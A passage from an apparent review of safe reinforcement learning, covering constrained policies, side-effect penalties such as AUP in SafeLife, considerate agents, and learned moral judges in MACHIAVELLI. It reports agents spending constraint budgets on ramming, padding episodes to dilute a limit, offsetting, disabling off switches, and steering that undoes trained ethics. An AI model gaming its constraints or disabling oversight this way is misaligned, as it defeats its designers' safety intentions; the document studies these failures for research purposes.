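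Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients' blood sugar in the healthy range between 83 and 89 percent of the time. With new patients, the figure fell to between 74 and 78 percent, below the target of 80, and all seven also missed the target for clinical risk. RCPO dropped from 83 to 74 percent. The eighth algorithm did badly even with the training patients. Training on one patient makes this a demanding test. The clinical targets also differ from the cost that the algorithms limited in training, so an agent could miss them without exceeding its limit.

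Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicts a patient's blood sugar after each likely recommendation and steers the agent away from those that look dangerous. The filter increased the time RCPO kept blood sugar in the healthy range by about 13 percentage points among type 2 patients with insulin pumps, but by only 1 point among those without pumps. It also depends on accurate forecasts, and an unannounced meal could make them wrong.

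### A limit that the agent can spend

Even on a familiar track, an agent that obeys an average limit may not drive as the designer hoped. With a limit of 0.3 contacts per race, the racing agent gets the highest average reward by ramming in one race out of eight and driving fairly in the others. Its average contact is 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 0.2 = 0.3, and its average reward is 1/8 × 10 + 7/8 × 6 = 6.5. If it always drove fairly, its average reward would be 6 and it would use only two thirds of the permitted contact.

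At the matching penalty weight of 5, ramming and fair driving are both worth 5. A fixed penalty of that size would give the agent no reason to prefer one mixture of the two over another, whereas the limit allows ramming in only one race out of eight. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random, which is not necessary in an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

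Now suppose ramming yields a reward of 15, as in the case where a fixed penalty of 7 failed to deter it. Under the limit, the penalty weight rises to 11 and average contact stays at 0.3, but the agent rams more than twice as often as before and no longer drives fairly. Its best mixture is now to ram in three races out of ten and hang back in the other seven, which yields 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.3, compared with about 7.1 for mixing ramming with fair driving.

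Under a limit, the agent uses its allowed contacts where each one adds the most reward. Ramming earns 11 more points than hanging back, for one contact. Fair driving earns 2 more points than hanging back, for 0.2 contacts, or 10 points per contact, so ramming is the better use of the allowed contacts however low the limit is. On the original track, a limit of 0.2 contacts per race would produce fair driving in every race. On this track, the agent would ram in two races out of ten and hang back in the other eight, averaging 6.2 points per race instead of the 6 it would earn by driving fairly.

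### Limits on single episodes and on the worst ones

An average can also hide rare but serious failures. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose average cost per episode is limited to 25. It incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of ten others. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, although one episode in ten reaches four times that limit.

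A designer can instead apply the limit to every episode. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. The budget starts at d and shrinks with every cost, and once it falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal reward. Because the agent observes the budget, it can learn to take more care as the budget runs down. If the designer varies the starting budget during training, a single policy can learn to handle a range of limits.

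However, the agent may still have a reason to use up its remaining budget. A driver allowed three contacts per race that has made none by the last lap can ram three times before the finish. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits how much of the budget each action may use, based on the budget and time left. This could prevent a burst of ramming at the end, but only if the system can predict how much an action will use before the agent takes it.

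A limit per race doesn't help in the three-policy example, where an agent makes at most one contact in a race. A limit of one allows the agent to ram in every race, while a limit of zero also rules out fair driving, which makes contact in one race out of five.

Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes. If that average is capped at 0.3, the racing agent can make contact in only three races out of 100. On the original track, it does best by driving fairly in 15 races and hanging back in the other 85, for an average payoff of 4.3.

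Tetteh and Fleming found something similar in simulated robots that had to reach goals among many hazards. In one such task, they tested four ways of tightening the constraint, including a version of Sootla and colleagues' method. As the penalties grew stronger, the robots' return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130, more than five times the limit of 25.

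Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots, whose cost counted the steps on which they moved too fast. One method kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on three of four tasks. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that such limits work when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. The running robots could do this, but in the hazard tasks safe episodes were either rare or earned almost nothing. The racing example has the same difficulty, since even fair driving can't reliably avoid contact. The evidence is only a correlation, because some method succeeded in every walking or running task and none succeeded in any hazard task.

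The successful method also required choosing penalty weights, which constraints were meant to avoid. Tetteh and Fleming fixed a weight for each task, from 0.06 for one of the hazard tasks to 30 for a hopping robot, because a self-adjusting weight had been unstable in a trial run.

### The cost and the threshold

For the racing agent, a better measure of harm may be more useful than a stricter limit on the number of contacts. Suppose a ram counts as 1 unit of harm and an accidental touch as 0.1. A limit of 0.3 in every race then rules out ramming and permits fair driving, even when the reward for ramming is 15. A limit of 0.3 on the average across races would still let the agent ram in about 29 percent of races on the original track and drive fairly in the rest.

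Someone still has to decide that a ram is ten times as bad as a touch. Sony's developers made a similar judgement when they tied GT Sophy's rear-end penalty to the difference in speed. The agent may also find contact that the measure scores too low, such as a shove that is scored at 0.29 but still pushes a rival off the road. It could then use that shove in every race without exceeding the limit.

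Someone also has to choose the threshold, although "in lava at most 1 percent of the time" is easier to discuss with a game designer than a penalty weight. Roy and colleagues' general method transferred from the arena to the larger world, but they had to change its settings. They made the lava limit ten times stricter, lowered the required success rate from 99 to 80 percent, and cut the learning rate for the penalty weights from 0.03 to 0.00005.

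A limit on the share of time spent on unwanted behavior can create its own loophole. A character whose route takes 100 steps, three of them through lava, breaks a 1 percent limit. It could comply by taking the same route and spending another 200 steps on safe ground. Discounting discourages such delays but doesn't rule them out.

A list of constraints may also be incomplete when the designer writes it and may stop being valid once the environment changes, as *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. For example, a limit on contact doesn't cover blocking a rival without touching it, and the update can't raise the penalty for blocking unless a constraint measures it.

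## Penalising side effects without listing them: the SafeLife experiments

A robot rewarded for fetching a parcel quickly might knock over a vase, scratch a door or unplug a freezer, and no designer could write a penalty or constraint for every such side effect. Side effects count as exploitative play when they save the robot time, because it then earns more reward by damaging things its owner cares about.

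In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a penalty that needs no list of side effects. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing. Damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, as when spilled paint spoils every plan that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designer intended, so the designer can still correct a faulty reward later.

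### Measuring an action by its effect on other goals

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted reward it could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing and R for the task reward, the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

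The designer chooses the penalty weight λ. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty the same regardless of the scale of the auxiliary goals' rewards.

Suppose a robot stands next to a vase and has two auxiliary goals. One gives a reward of 10 for putting the vase on a shelf, and the other gives 10 for reaching the window. If the robot does nothing on this step, each goal is worth 8.1 after discounting. Stepping round the vase brings the window one step closer and delays the shelf goal by one step. Walking through the vase also brings the window closer, but breaks the vase. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 0.67, the default weight in the 2019 experiments.

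| Action | Shelf goal | Window goal | Total change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step round the vase | 7.29 | 9 | 1.71 | 0.07 |
| Walk through the vase | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.37 |

Stepping round the vase incurs only a small penalty because the robot can walk back. The robot will break the vase only if the shortcut adds more than about 0.3 to its task reward.

The formula counts gains as well as losses, so even moving closer to the window adds to the penalty. Turner and colleagues chose this because a robot that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. However, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

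Turner and colleagues first tested AUP on small grids, using auxiliary goals that assigned a random reward to every state. In one level, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck. Five of these auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from cornering the crate, although none was designed for that purpose.

The weight λ had an upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could get no reward from any auxiliary goal. The two sums in the formula were then equal, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this was negative and the agent never finished.

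### A test built on the Game of Life

Those grids had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. Some patterns are stable, others pulse or travel, and changing a single square can destroy a whole pattern.

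The SafeLife agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy life in the squares next to it. Depending on the level, it earns 3 points for each live cell it adds to a marked blue area or 1 point for each red cell it removes. It then heads for an exit. Green patterns, many of them fragile, lie in and around its work area but don't affect its score. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

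The green cells represent all the side effects that a designer failed to foresee, so the agent has to learn to spare them without a reward that singles them out. Wainwright and Eckersley call it "cheating" to protect the green cells by penalising damage to them, even though a designer could easily do so.

Agents trained on the score alone caused 30 to 50 percent less damage after the first part of training, as they learned to concentrate on the task. After that, they became more efficient but no safer. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level. It worked moderately well where nothing moved by itself. Near spawners, however, new yellow cells triggered the penalty whatever the agent did, so the agent had a reason to destroy the spawners.

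### One auxiliary goal in four tasks

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife. The game has billions of states, so an agent would take far too long to learn how to pursue goals that pay a random amount in each one. They used a single auxiliary goal instead and trained each agent in three stages:

- For 100,000 steps, the agent moves at random and collects pictures of the game. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each picture into a single number from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
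- For the next million steps, the agent learns how much of this auxiliary reward it could collect after each action.
- For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learns the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1 so that early penalties don't stop it from learning.

This version of the formula leaves out the division by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so its weights are not comparable with the earlier 0.67.

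The researchers compared AUP with agents trained by the standard algorithms PPO and DQN without a side-effect penalty, and with an agent penalised for every change from the starting state. They scored side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

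| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward, compared with PPO's | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Less reward, also few side effects |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Building near spawners | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same | Less reward, far fewer side effects |

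AUP did worst at protecting green cells in the removal task, where it prevented only a quarter of the damage. In the building task with more green cells, it also reduced the agent's reward and lengthened episodes to about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. The starting-state penalty limited side effects well in the three tasks without spawners, partly because it nearly matched the test used to measure them. If nothing moves by itself, a penalty for changing any cell also penalises changes to green cells.

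AUP sometimes earned more than PPO, which is surprising because the penalty only subtracts reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also acted as reward shaping and helped the agent learn faster. In the easier building task, the AUP agent began training on its task 1.1 million steps late and still overtook PPO by step 2.8 million. AUP could not have outperformed an optimal policy for the task reward, but PPO had not necessarily found one.

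The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a second experiment on the easier building task, the same default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, not 28 percent. Results also varied with the levels the program happened to generate. In the main experiment, the researchers tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on, so the scores in the table don't measure transfer to new levels.

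The second experiment also used sets of 16 and 32 levels, and a version with a new level in every episode. Side effects generally increased with the number of levels, but for each number of levels, even the worst AUP setting caused less damage than PPO. With a new level in every episode, one setting greatly reduced side effects without reducing reward, but it compressed each picture into 16 numbers instead of one.

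### What the designer still has to supply

The AUP formula has no terms for vases, green cells or any other object, so a designer can write it before seeing the environment. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easier building task, then used them for the other three tasks with some changes to the training schedule. AUP reduced side effects in all four, which is some evidence that the reward design transfers. But the tasks shared the same physics and agent, so they are much more alike than a racing game and an orchard.

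A designer must also choose the auxiliary goals. When Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the squares in a shrunken picture, side effects fell only slightly in most tasks. But near spawners, this version matched AUP's reward and avoided 48 percent of PPO's side effects. More goals had helped in the small grids, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and more than two worked poorly. The researchers had no firm explanation for this.

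The penalty weight also needs tuning. In the easier building task, raising the final weight from the default of 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and larger weights made it stop moving. The weight must also be low enough to allow irreversible changes that the task requires. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent cannot make an omelette if the penalty for breaking eggs outweighs the reward for the meal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, since an overcautious agent does less damage than a reckless one.

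*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes the need to guess a weight by adjusting it while the agent is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also lets the designer replace the Q-values with any scoring functions. Somebody presumably still has to define an undesirable outcome.

It is unclear how far such methods extend beyond games. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says existing impact measures are usable only in relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require an observable environment state. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when testing them rather than when training them. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so risky actions do no harm.

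### Compared with what?

AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, known as the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. also examined two simpler baselines, both of which gave agents an incentive to behave strangely.

The first baseline is the starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' levels, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be restored, so agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt under two of the three impact measures tested. They could have reached their own goal just as quickly without touching it.

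The second baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that state the person has eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt before the vase falls off and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent receives a penalty on every step that the vase stays intact. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting because the agent cancels its effect on the world, including the effect its designer wanted.

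The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. It penalises the agent once, on the step when the agent moves the vase. On the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving it there.

However, a stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks several steps later, when it would break even if the agent did nothing. To catch such effects, the agent can use a model of the environment to compare two predicted futures, one in which it acts and then does nothing and one in which it does nothing throughout.

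Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five levels. The unwanted behaviours were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
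| AUP, inaction since the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, no model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version without a model failed the off-switch level because it underestimated the effect of disabling the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. Turner and colleagues calculate that disabling the switch now is worth only 1 more than doing nothing, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. Disabling it is worth 1/(1 − γ) more than being shut down, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The SafeLife agents also had no model, so they too could have missed damage that began later.

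All the AUP versions in the table used the same weight in every level, but Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each level and kept the best. Their results are good evidence about which baselines can work, but they don't show that one weight will work everywhere.

Doing nothing can also cause harm, as in a car on a winding road, where it soon leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that if inaction is the baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley worry that an agent might take its hands off the wheel because that seems the least disruptive choice. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a designer who specifies this is again building knowledge about driving into the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's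 2021 proposal for another possible reference point, the expected performance of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human.

### Imagining the other agent's position

AUP preserves what the agent itself can still do, which may not protect anyone else. An agent that locks someone in a room and keeps the key can open the door whenever it likes, so its own options hardly change, but the person inside has lost nearly all of theirs. (AUP did avoid the person in the small grid, presumably because the random goals depended on the whole grid, including whether the person was still there.)

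An agent that shares rewards or has an aversion to inequality does take others into account, but it must know what they earn. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to avoid this with Empathic DQN, an agent that imagines changing places with the other agent and estimates how much reward it would expect there. It learns an ordinary Q-function for itself and a second one, Q_emp, which it uses to choose actions. The training target for the second is

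β × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − β) × γ max Q(s″, a′)

where s′ is the next state, s″ is the same state with the two agents swapped, and β is a selfishness weight. At β = 1, the agent considers only itself.

Suppose a cleaning robot's future is worth 10 if it runs over a cat and 9 if it goes around it. In the cat's position, the robot would value the two outcomes at 0 and 8. With β = 0.5, and ignoring the single step of discounting, running over the cat is worth 5 and going around it is worth 8.5. The robot would run over the cat only if β were above about 0.89.

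In the first test, a robot earned 1 point for each step it survived, up to 500, while a cat wandered at random. When they collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average, partly because a selfish robot could remove the only danger in the room by harming the cat. A tailored penalty of 100 for harming the cat also reduced the harm.

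In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1, and every later one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. An ordinary agent hoarded batteries. Rewards were most equal at β = 0.5, but at 0.25 the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

Empathic DQN needs no penalty for harming cats, but the programmers had to write code to find the cat and construct the view from its position, even when the robot could not see the cat. The method also assumes that both agents have similar preferences, so a robot that earns reward by plugging itself into a wall socket might predict that a cat would enjoy doing the same. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss.

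*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) applies the stepwise baseline to imagined situations. Its agent estimates what an action would cause in those situations, compares this with the effects of doing nothing on that step, and is penalised only for negative effects.

### Leaving the key for the next agent

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, drop the assumption that others want what the agent wants. Their agent receives a reward for the future prospects of whoever uses the environment after it. On its last step, it gets

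α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) × V(s′)

and on every earlier step only α₁r₁. Here r₁ is its ordinary reward, and V(s′) is what another agent could expect to earn from the state it leaves behind. P(V) is the probability that V is the right estimate. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others.

One test used Craft-World, a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer and build a box in a factory. The factory has only one key. With α₂ = 0, the first agent left with the key, so the next one could not build anything. With a small positive α₂, it put the key back on its way out. With a large α₂, it carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory, although the next agent could have fetched them at least as easily.

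In another version, both agents were present at once, and the first received α₂ times the second's reward throughout.

| Weight on the other agent, α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90 (about 0.011). If α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, which only shifts 8 points from the first agent to the second. A designer could choose α₂ from a wide range because keeping the key harms the second agent much more than it helps the first.

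The weight mattered more in a level with three agents, one of which owned a garden and lost 20 points whenever somebody walked through it. An agent cut through the garden when it ignored the owner's losses, and walked around it when it gave them the same weight as its own. At a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points for a fence, which also forced the third agent to take a longer route.

Alamdari and colleagues also proposed one reward that counts only the worst-off successor and another that counts only harm relative to the starting state. They compared these with the average-based reward in a level where six agents took turns with a doll. With the average-based reward, the first agent left the doll near most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it shortened the longest walk any of them had to make to the doll. With the harm-based reward, it left the doll where it was, because moving it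 would have disadvantaged one agent.

The reward can give an agent a new reason never to finish its task, because finishing brings a loss if others' prospects are negative. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent can always finish. In Craft-World, the agent lost 1 point at each step.

The agent in these experiments had correct information about what others wanted and could do. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how an agent would learn this in a realistic setting, and how to compare agents whose rewards are on different scales. In the version with both agents present, the second followed a fixed policy, so it could not learn to exploit the first agent's consideration.

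## Text adventure games: penalties from a learned judge of harmful acts

The agent that put back the key in Craft-World had correct information about what the next agent wanted. When nobody can supply that information, a designer can train a second program on examples of harmful and harmless acts and use it to judge the agent's next action. Sony's developers had too few labelled examples to do this for collisions. It is easier in text adventures, because the game describes actions in words and a language model has usually been trained on enough text to connect "rob" or "poison" with harm.

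One judge can work across many games, so nobody has to write a new penalty for each. But it isn't quite a general-purpose objective, because people have to choose the acts it detects and label examples of them.

### A conscience for old adventure games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built an early version for 25 text adventures by the 1980s game company Infocom. Students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked every morally significant act and graded it from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The games' scoring is a poor guide to conduct, because 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs were immoral under this scheme.

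The researchers used these labels only for testing. Their judge was a language model, RoBERTa, that had learned from a separate collection of short moral scenarios. It read each action as a sentence beginning with "I" and returned a score for how immoral the action was. The agent chose actions by their Q-values, its estimates of future reward, and the judge lowered some of them:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − c if the judge's score is above a threshold, and Q(s, a) otherwise

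The researchers called this an artificial conscience. They set c to 10, which in effect banned any action the judge flagged as harmful. Changing the agent's choices directly by lowering Q-values is called policy shaping. It can deter a harmful action the first time, whereas a penalty in the reward teaches the agent only after it has taken the action.

| Version | Immorality per episode | Share of the game's points earned |
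|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned judge, penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Learned judge, lowered Q-values | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels, penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels, lowered Q-values | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The learned judge cut immorality by 39 percent with almost no loss of points. About half of that reduction came from two games, Starcross and Moonmist, and in three games the agent behaved worse with the judge than without it. The reward penalty was only 0.5, which may partly explain its weaker results. Using the true labels instead of the judge nearly eliminated the remaining harm, so most of that harm was due to the judge's mistakes.

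The small loss in score is weak evidence that agents can win without doing harm, because these agents earned under 4 percent of the available points and so seldom got far enough to test whether winning required it. The expert walkthroughs, which included few unnecessary immoral actions and earned every point, had an average immorality of 14.12.

### MACHIAVELLI's games and labels

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much larger test, MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list instead of composing its own commands, which makes progress much easier than in the Infocom games.

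*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups of labels. Ethical violations include 13 kinds of act, among them deception, killing, stealing, spying and manipulation. Disutility means reducing other characters' well-being. Power covers physical energy, money, influence over well-being and social influence. Each label records the answer to a set question about the scene, such as whether the player kills another character. The definitions are broad, so deception includes white lies and impersonation, and manipulation includes bribery.

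*Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a blog post by a programmer who rebuilt the benchmark, explains that a language model wrote the labels and that these correlated well with labels written by people. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the labels they used as the combined judgements of experts.

Violations, disutility and power are totals over a whole game, scaled so that a player choosing at random scores 100. A score of 150 for killing means 50% more killings than the random player. An agent that survives longer can score higher because it has more scenes in which to do harm.

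### Points against violations

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of ten games for 50,000 steps, with points as its only reward. They trained a second set of agents with Pan and colleagues' version of the artificial conscience. It works like the Infocom version, but its judge gives separate scores for immorality, disutility and power, and each score above its threshold lowers the action's Q-value. They also tested an older language model, LLaMA 2 7B, which had no training on the games. In one version of the prompt, they asked it to pursue achievements, and in another, to play as a good and moral person.

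| Agent | Points, % of those available | Power | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7 | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101 | 98 | 104 |
| Language model, moral prompt | 12.4 | 99 | 101 | 97 |

The conscience removed most of the agent's excess harm and lowered its score by only about 7 percent. An agent that picks actions at random still does slightly less harm, but it earns less than half as many points. Of the agents in the table, the one with the conscience has by far the best combination of high score and low harm.

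The size of the problem depends on the choice of games. Pan and colleagues reserved 30 games for testing because agents that maximised points behaved badly in them, and Mujtaba's team took its ten from those 30. The points-trained agent's average of 162 for killing is therefore weak evidence of how often points and decent conduct conflict across all 134 games. Results for killing also varied widely among the ten games, with a standard deviation of 190.

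### Adjusting an agent after training

The conscience has to be in place while the agent learns, and training takes several hours per game. Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to change an agent's conduct without retraining it, so they applied the judge only when the finished agent played. Their method, test-time policy shaping, has four steps:

- Train one classifier for each attribute, such as killing or deception, on scenes and choices from MACHIAVELLI's training games. None of the ten test games is among them.
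- In each new scene, have the classifier score every available action. Reverse the sign of the scores if the aim is to reduce the attribute, then convert them into probabilities that add up to 1.
- Convert the trained agent's Q-values into probabilities in the same way.
- Mix the two and draw the action from the result.

The mixture is

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_judge(a)

where α is the judge's share of the decision. With several attributes, P_judge is the average of their probabilities.

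Suppose the agent meets a guard and has a 70 percent chance of killing him, a 20 percent chance of bribing him and a 10 percent chance of waiting. The killing classifier scores these actions 3, −1 and −1. Reversing the signs and converting the scores to probabilities gives killing about 1 percent and splits the rest equally between bribing and waiting.

| Judge's share, α | Kill | Bribe | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
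| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 1 | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

With α at 1, the method reduced killing to 50, compared with 162 for the original agent and 102 for the agent trained with the conscience. Deception fell to 65 and intending harm to 47. The researchers steered each agent on a single attribute, so these figures come from different agents. Total violations averaged 95 across those agents. For physical harm, the paper reports both 62 and 91.

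At α = 0.5, the agent earned 15.6 percent of the points, about half of what it had earned before, and at α = 1 it earned 11.9 percent, no more than the random player. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method beats the conscience on ethical behaviour. This is true of the lowest violation scores they reached, but their agent earned far fewer points than the conscience agent for the same number of violations. With α at 0.2, both had 106 total violations, but their agent earned 19.2 percent of the points instead of 27.7.

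### Why a small share for the judge costs so much

The formula may explain this. When a scene involves no killing, the killing classifier should give every action roughly the same score, so P_judge is close to a random choice. The judge therefore disrupts the agent's play even in these scenes. At α = 0.5, an agent that would pick the best of three harmless actions 90 percent of the time picks it only 62 percent of the time.

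That disruption could also explain much of the improvement in conduct, because a more random agent moves towards the random player's score of 100 however the judge scores its actions. Another experiment in the same work provides a check, because the researchers steered the points-trained agent towards each attribute instead of away from it.

| Judge's share, α | Points, away / towards | Deception, away / towards | All violations, away / towards |
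|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 142 | 162 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 / 19.3 | 92 / 111 | 106 / 108 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 / 14.4 | 71 / 159 | 96 / 110 |

At α = 0.2, agents steered towards harm committed far fewer violations than the original agent, and almost as few as agents steered away from it, so most of the fall in total violations must come from the disruption that steering causes. The judge's own effect is the gap between the two directions, which for deception is 19 points at α = 0.2 and 88 at α = 0.8. The classifiers control the attribute they target only when they have a large share of the decision, and by then the agent has lost most of what it learned about winning.

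An agent might keep more of its points if the judge did not penalize it in harmless scenes. The conscience roughly does this by changing a Q-value only when a score passes a threshold, and the Infocom experiments suggest that the threshold helps. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the threshold with a penalty proportional to the judge's score, the agent earned fewer points (3.08 percent instead of 3.64) and behaved worse (2.42 instead of 1.90).

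The reversed experiment also shows that this kind of steering can undo earlier training. In agents trained with the conscience, it raised killing from 102 to 163 and deception from 98 to 162. The researchers present this as useful when the original values were wrong, but an operator with bad intentions could use it equally well.

### Less killing, more lying

In the example of the guard, a judge that penalizes only killing treats a bribe the same as waiting, although a bribe counts as manipulation. Mujtaba and colleagues found such trade-offs. Across their agents, killing, physical harm, stealing and power-seeking tended to rise and fall together. Deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games.

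A designer who targets killing may therefore also reduce stealing but increase deception. The researchers also steered agents on pairs of attributes chosen from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm. Steering on two attributes at once at α = 0.5 brought total violations to 97, compared with 100 for one at a time, and points fell from 15.6 to 14.1. These tests weighted both attributes equally, so a designer who thinks a killing is worse than a lie would again have to choose weights.

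### What the judge gets wrong

The classifiers detected 94 percent of killings, but judging by the reported scores, only about one in nine of the actions they flagged as killings was one. For unfairness, only about one in 75 flagged actions was unfair. Killings are rare, with roughly 100 examples among some 20,000 other choices, while the classifiers learned from equal numbers of each. The researchers preferred false alarms to missed violations. A false alarm does no damage if every action in the scene triggers it equally, but otherwise it pushes the agent away from a harmless action, which may be the winning move.

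Even an agent that consulted the true labels at every step scored 30 for killing and 34 for deception. Some scenes offer no innocent action, and some achievements require a violation. The labels also don't account for reasons. A white lie that saves a life still counts as deception, which probably matters in *Undercover Agent*, one of the ten test games. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled an act immoral if it had any bad aspect, even one that the circumstances might outweigh. Their judge was given only the action itself, so "I take the bread" would get the same score in the agent's own kitchen as in a stranger's.

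Other acts are harmful because of what happens next. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Jev, as a detector of bad conduct, partly on pairs of choices from MACHIAVELLI. They found that the labels for these pairs depended on annotated consequences that neither the scene nor the choices revealed. If opening a gate lets wolves into a village three scenes later, a judge that reads only "open the gate" cannot detect the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a penalty in the reward has an advantage here because it can take effect after the consequences are visible.

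Jev had no training on MACHIAVELLI, and its accuracy still varied with the games. It ranked a harmful choice above a harmless one 92 percent of the time on one set of games and 85 percent of the time on a separate set.

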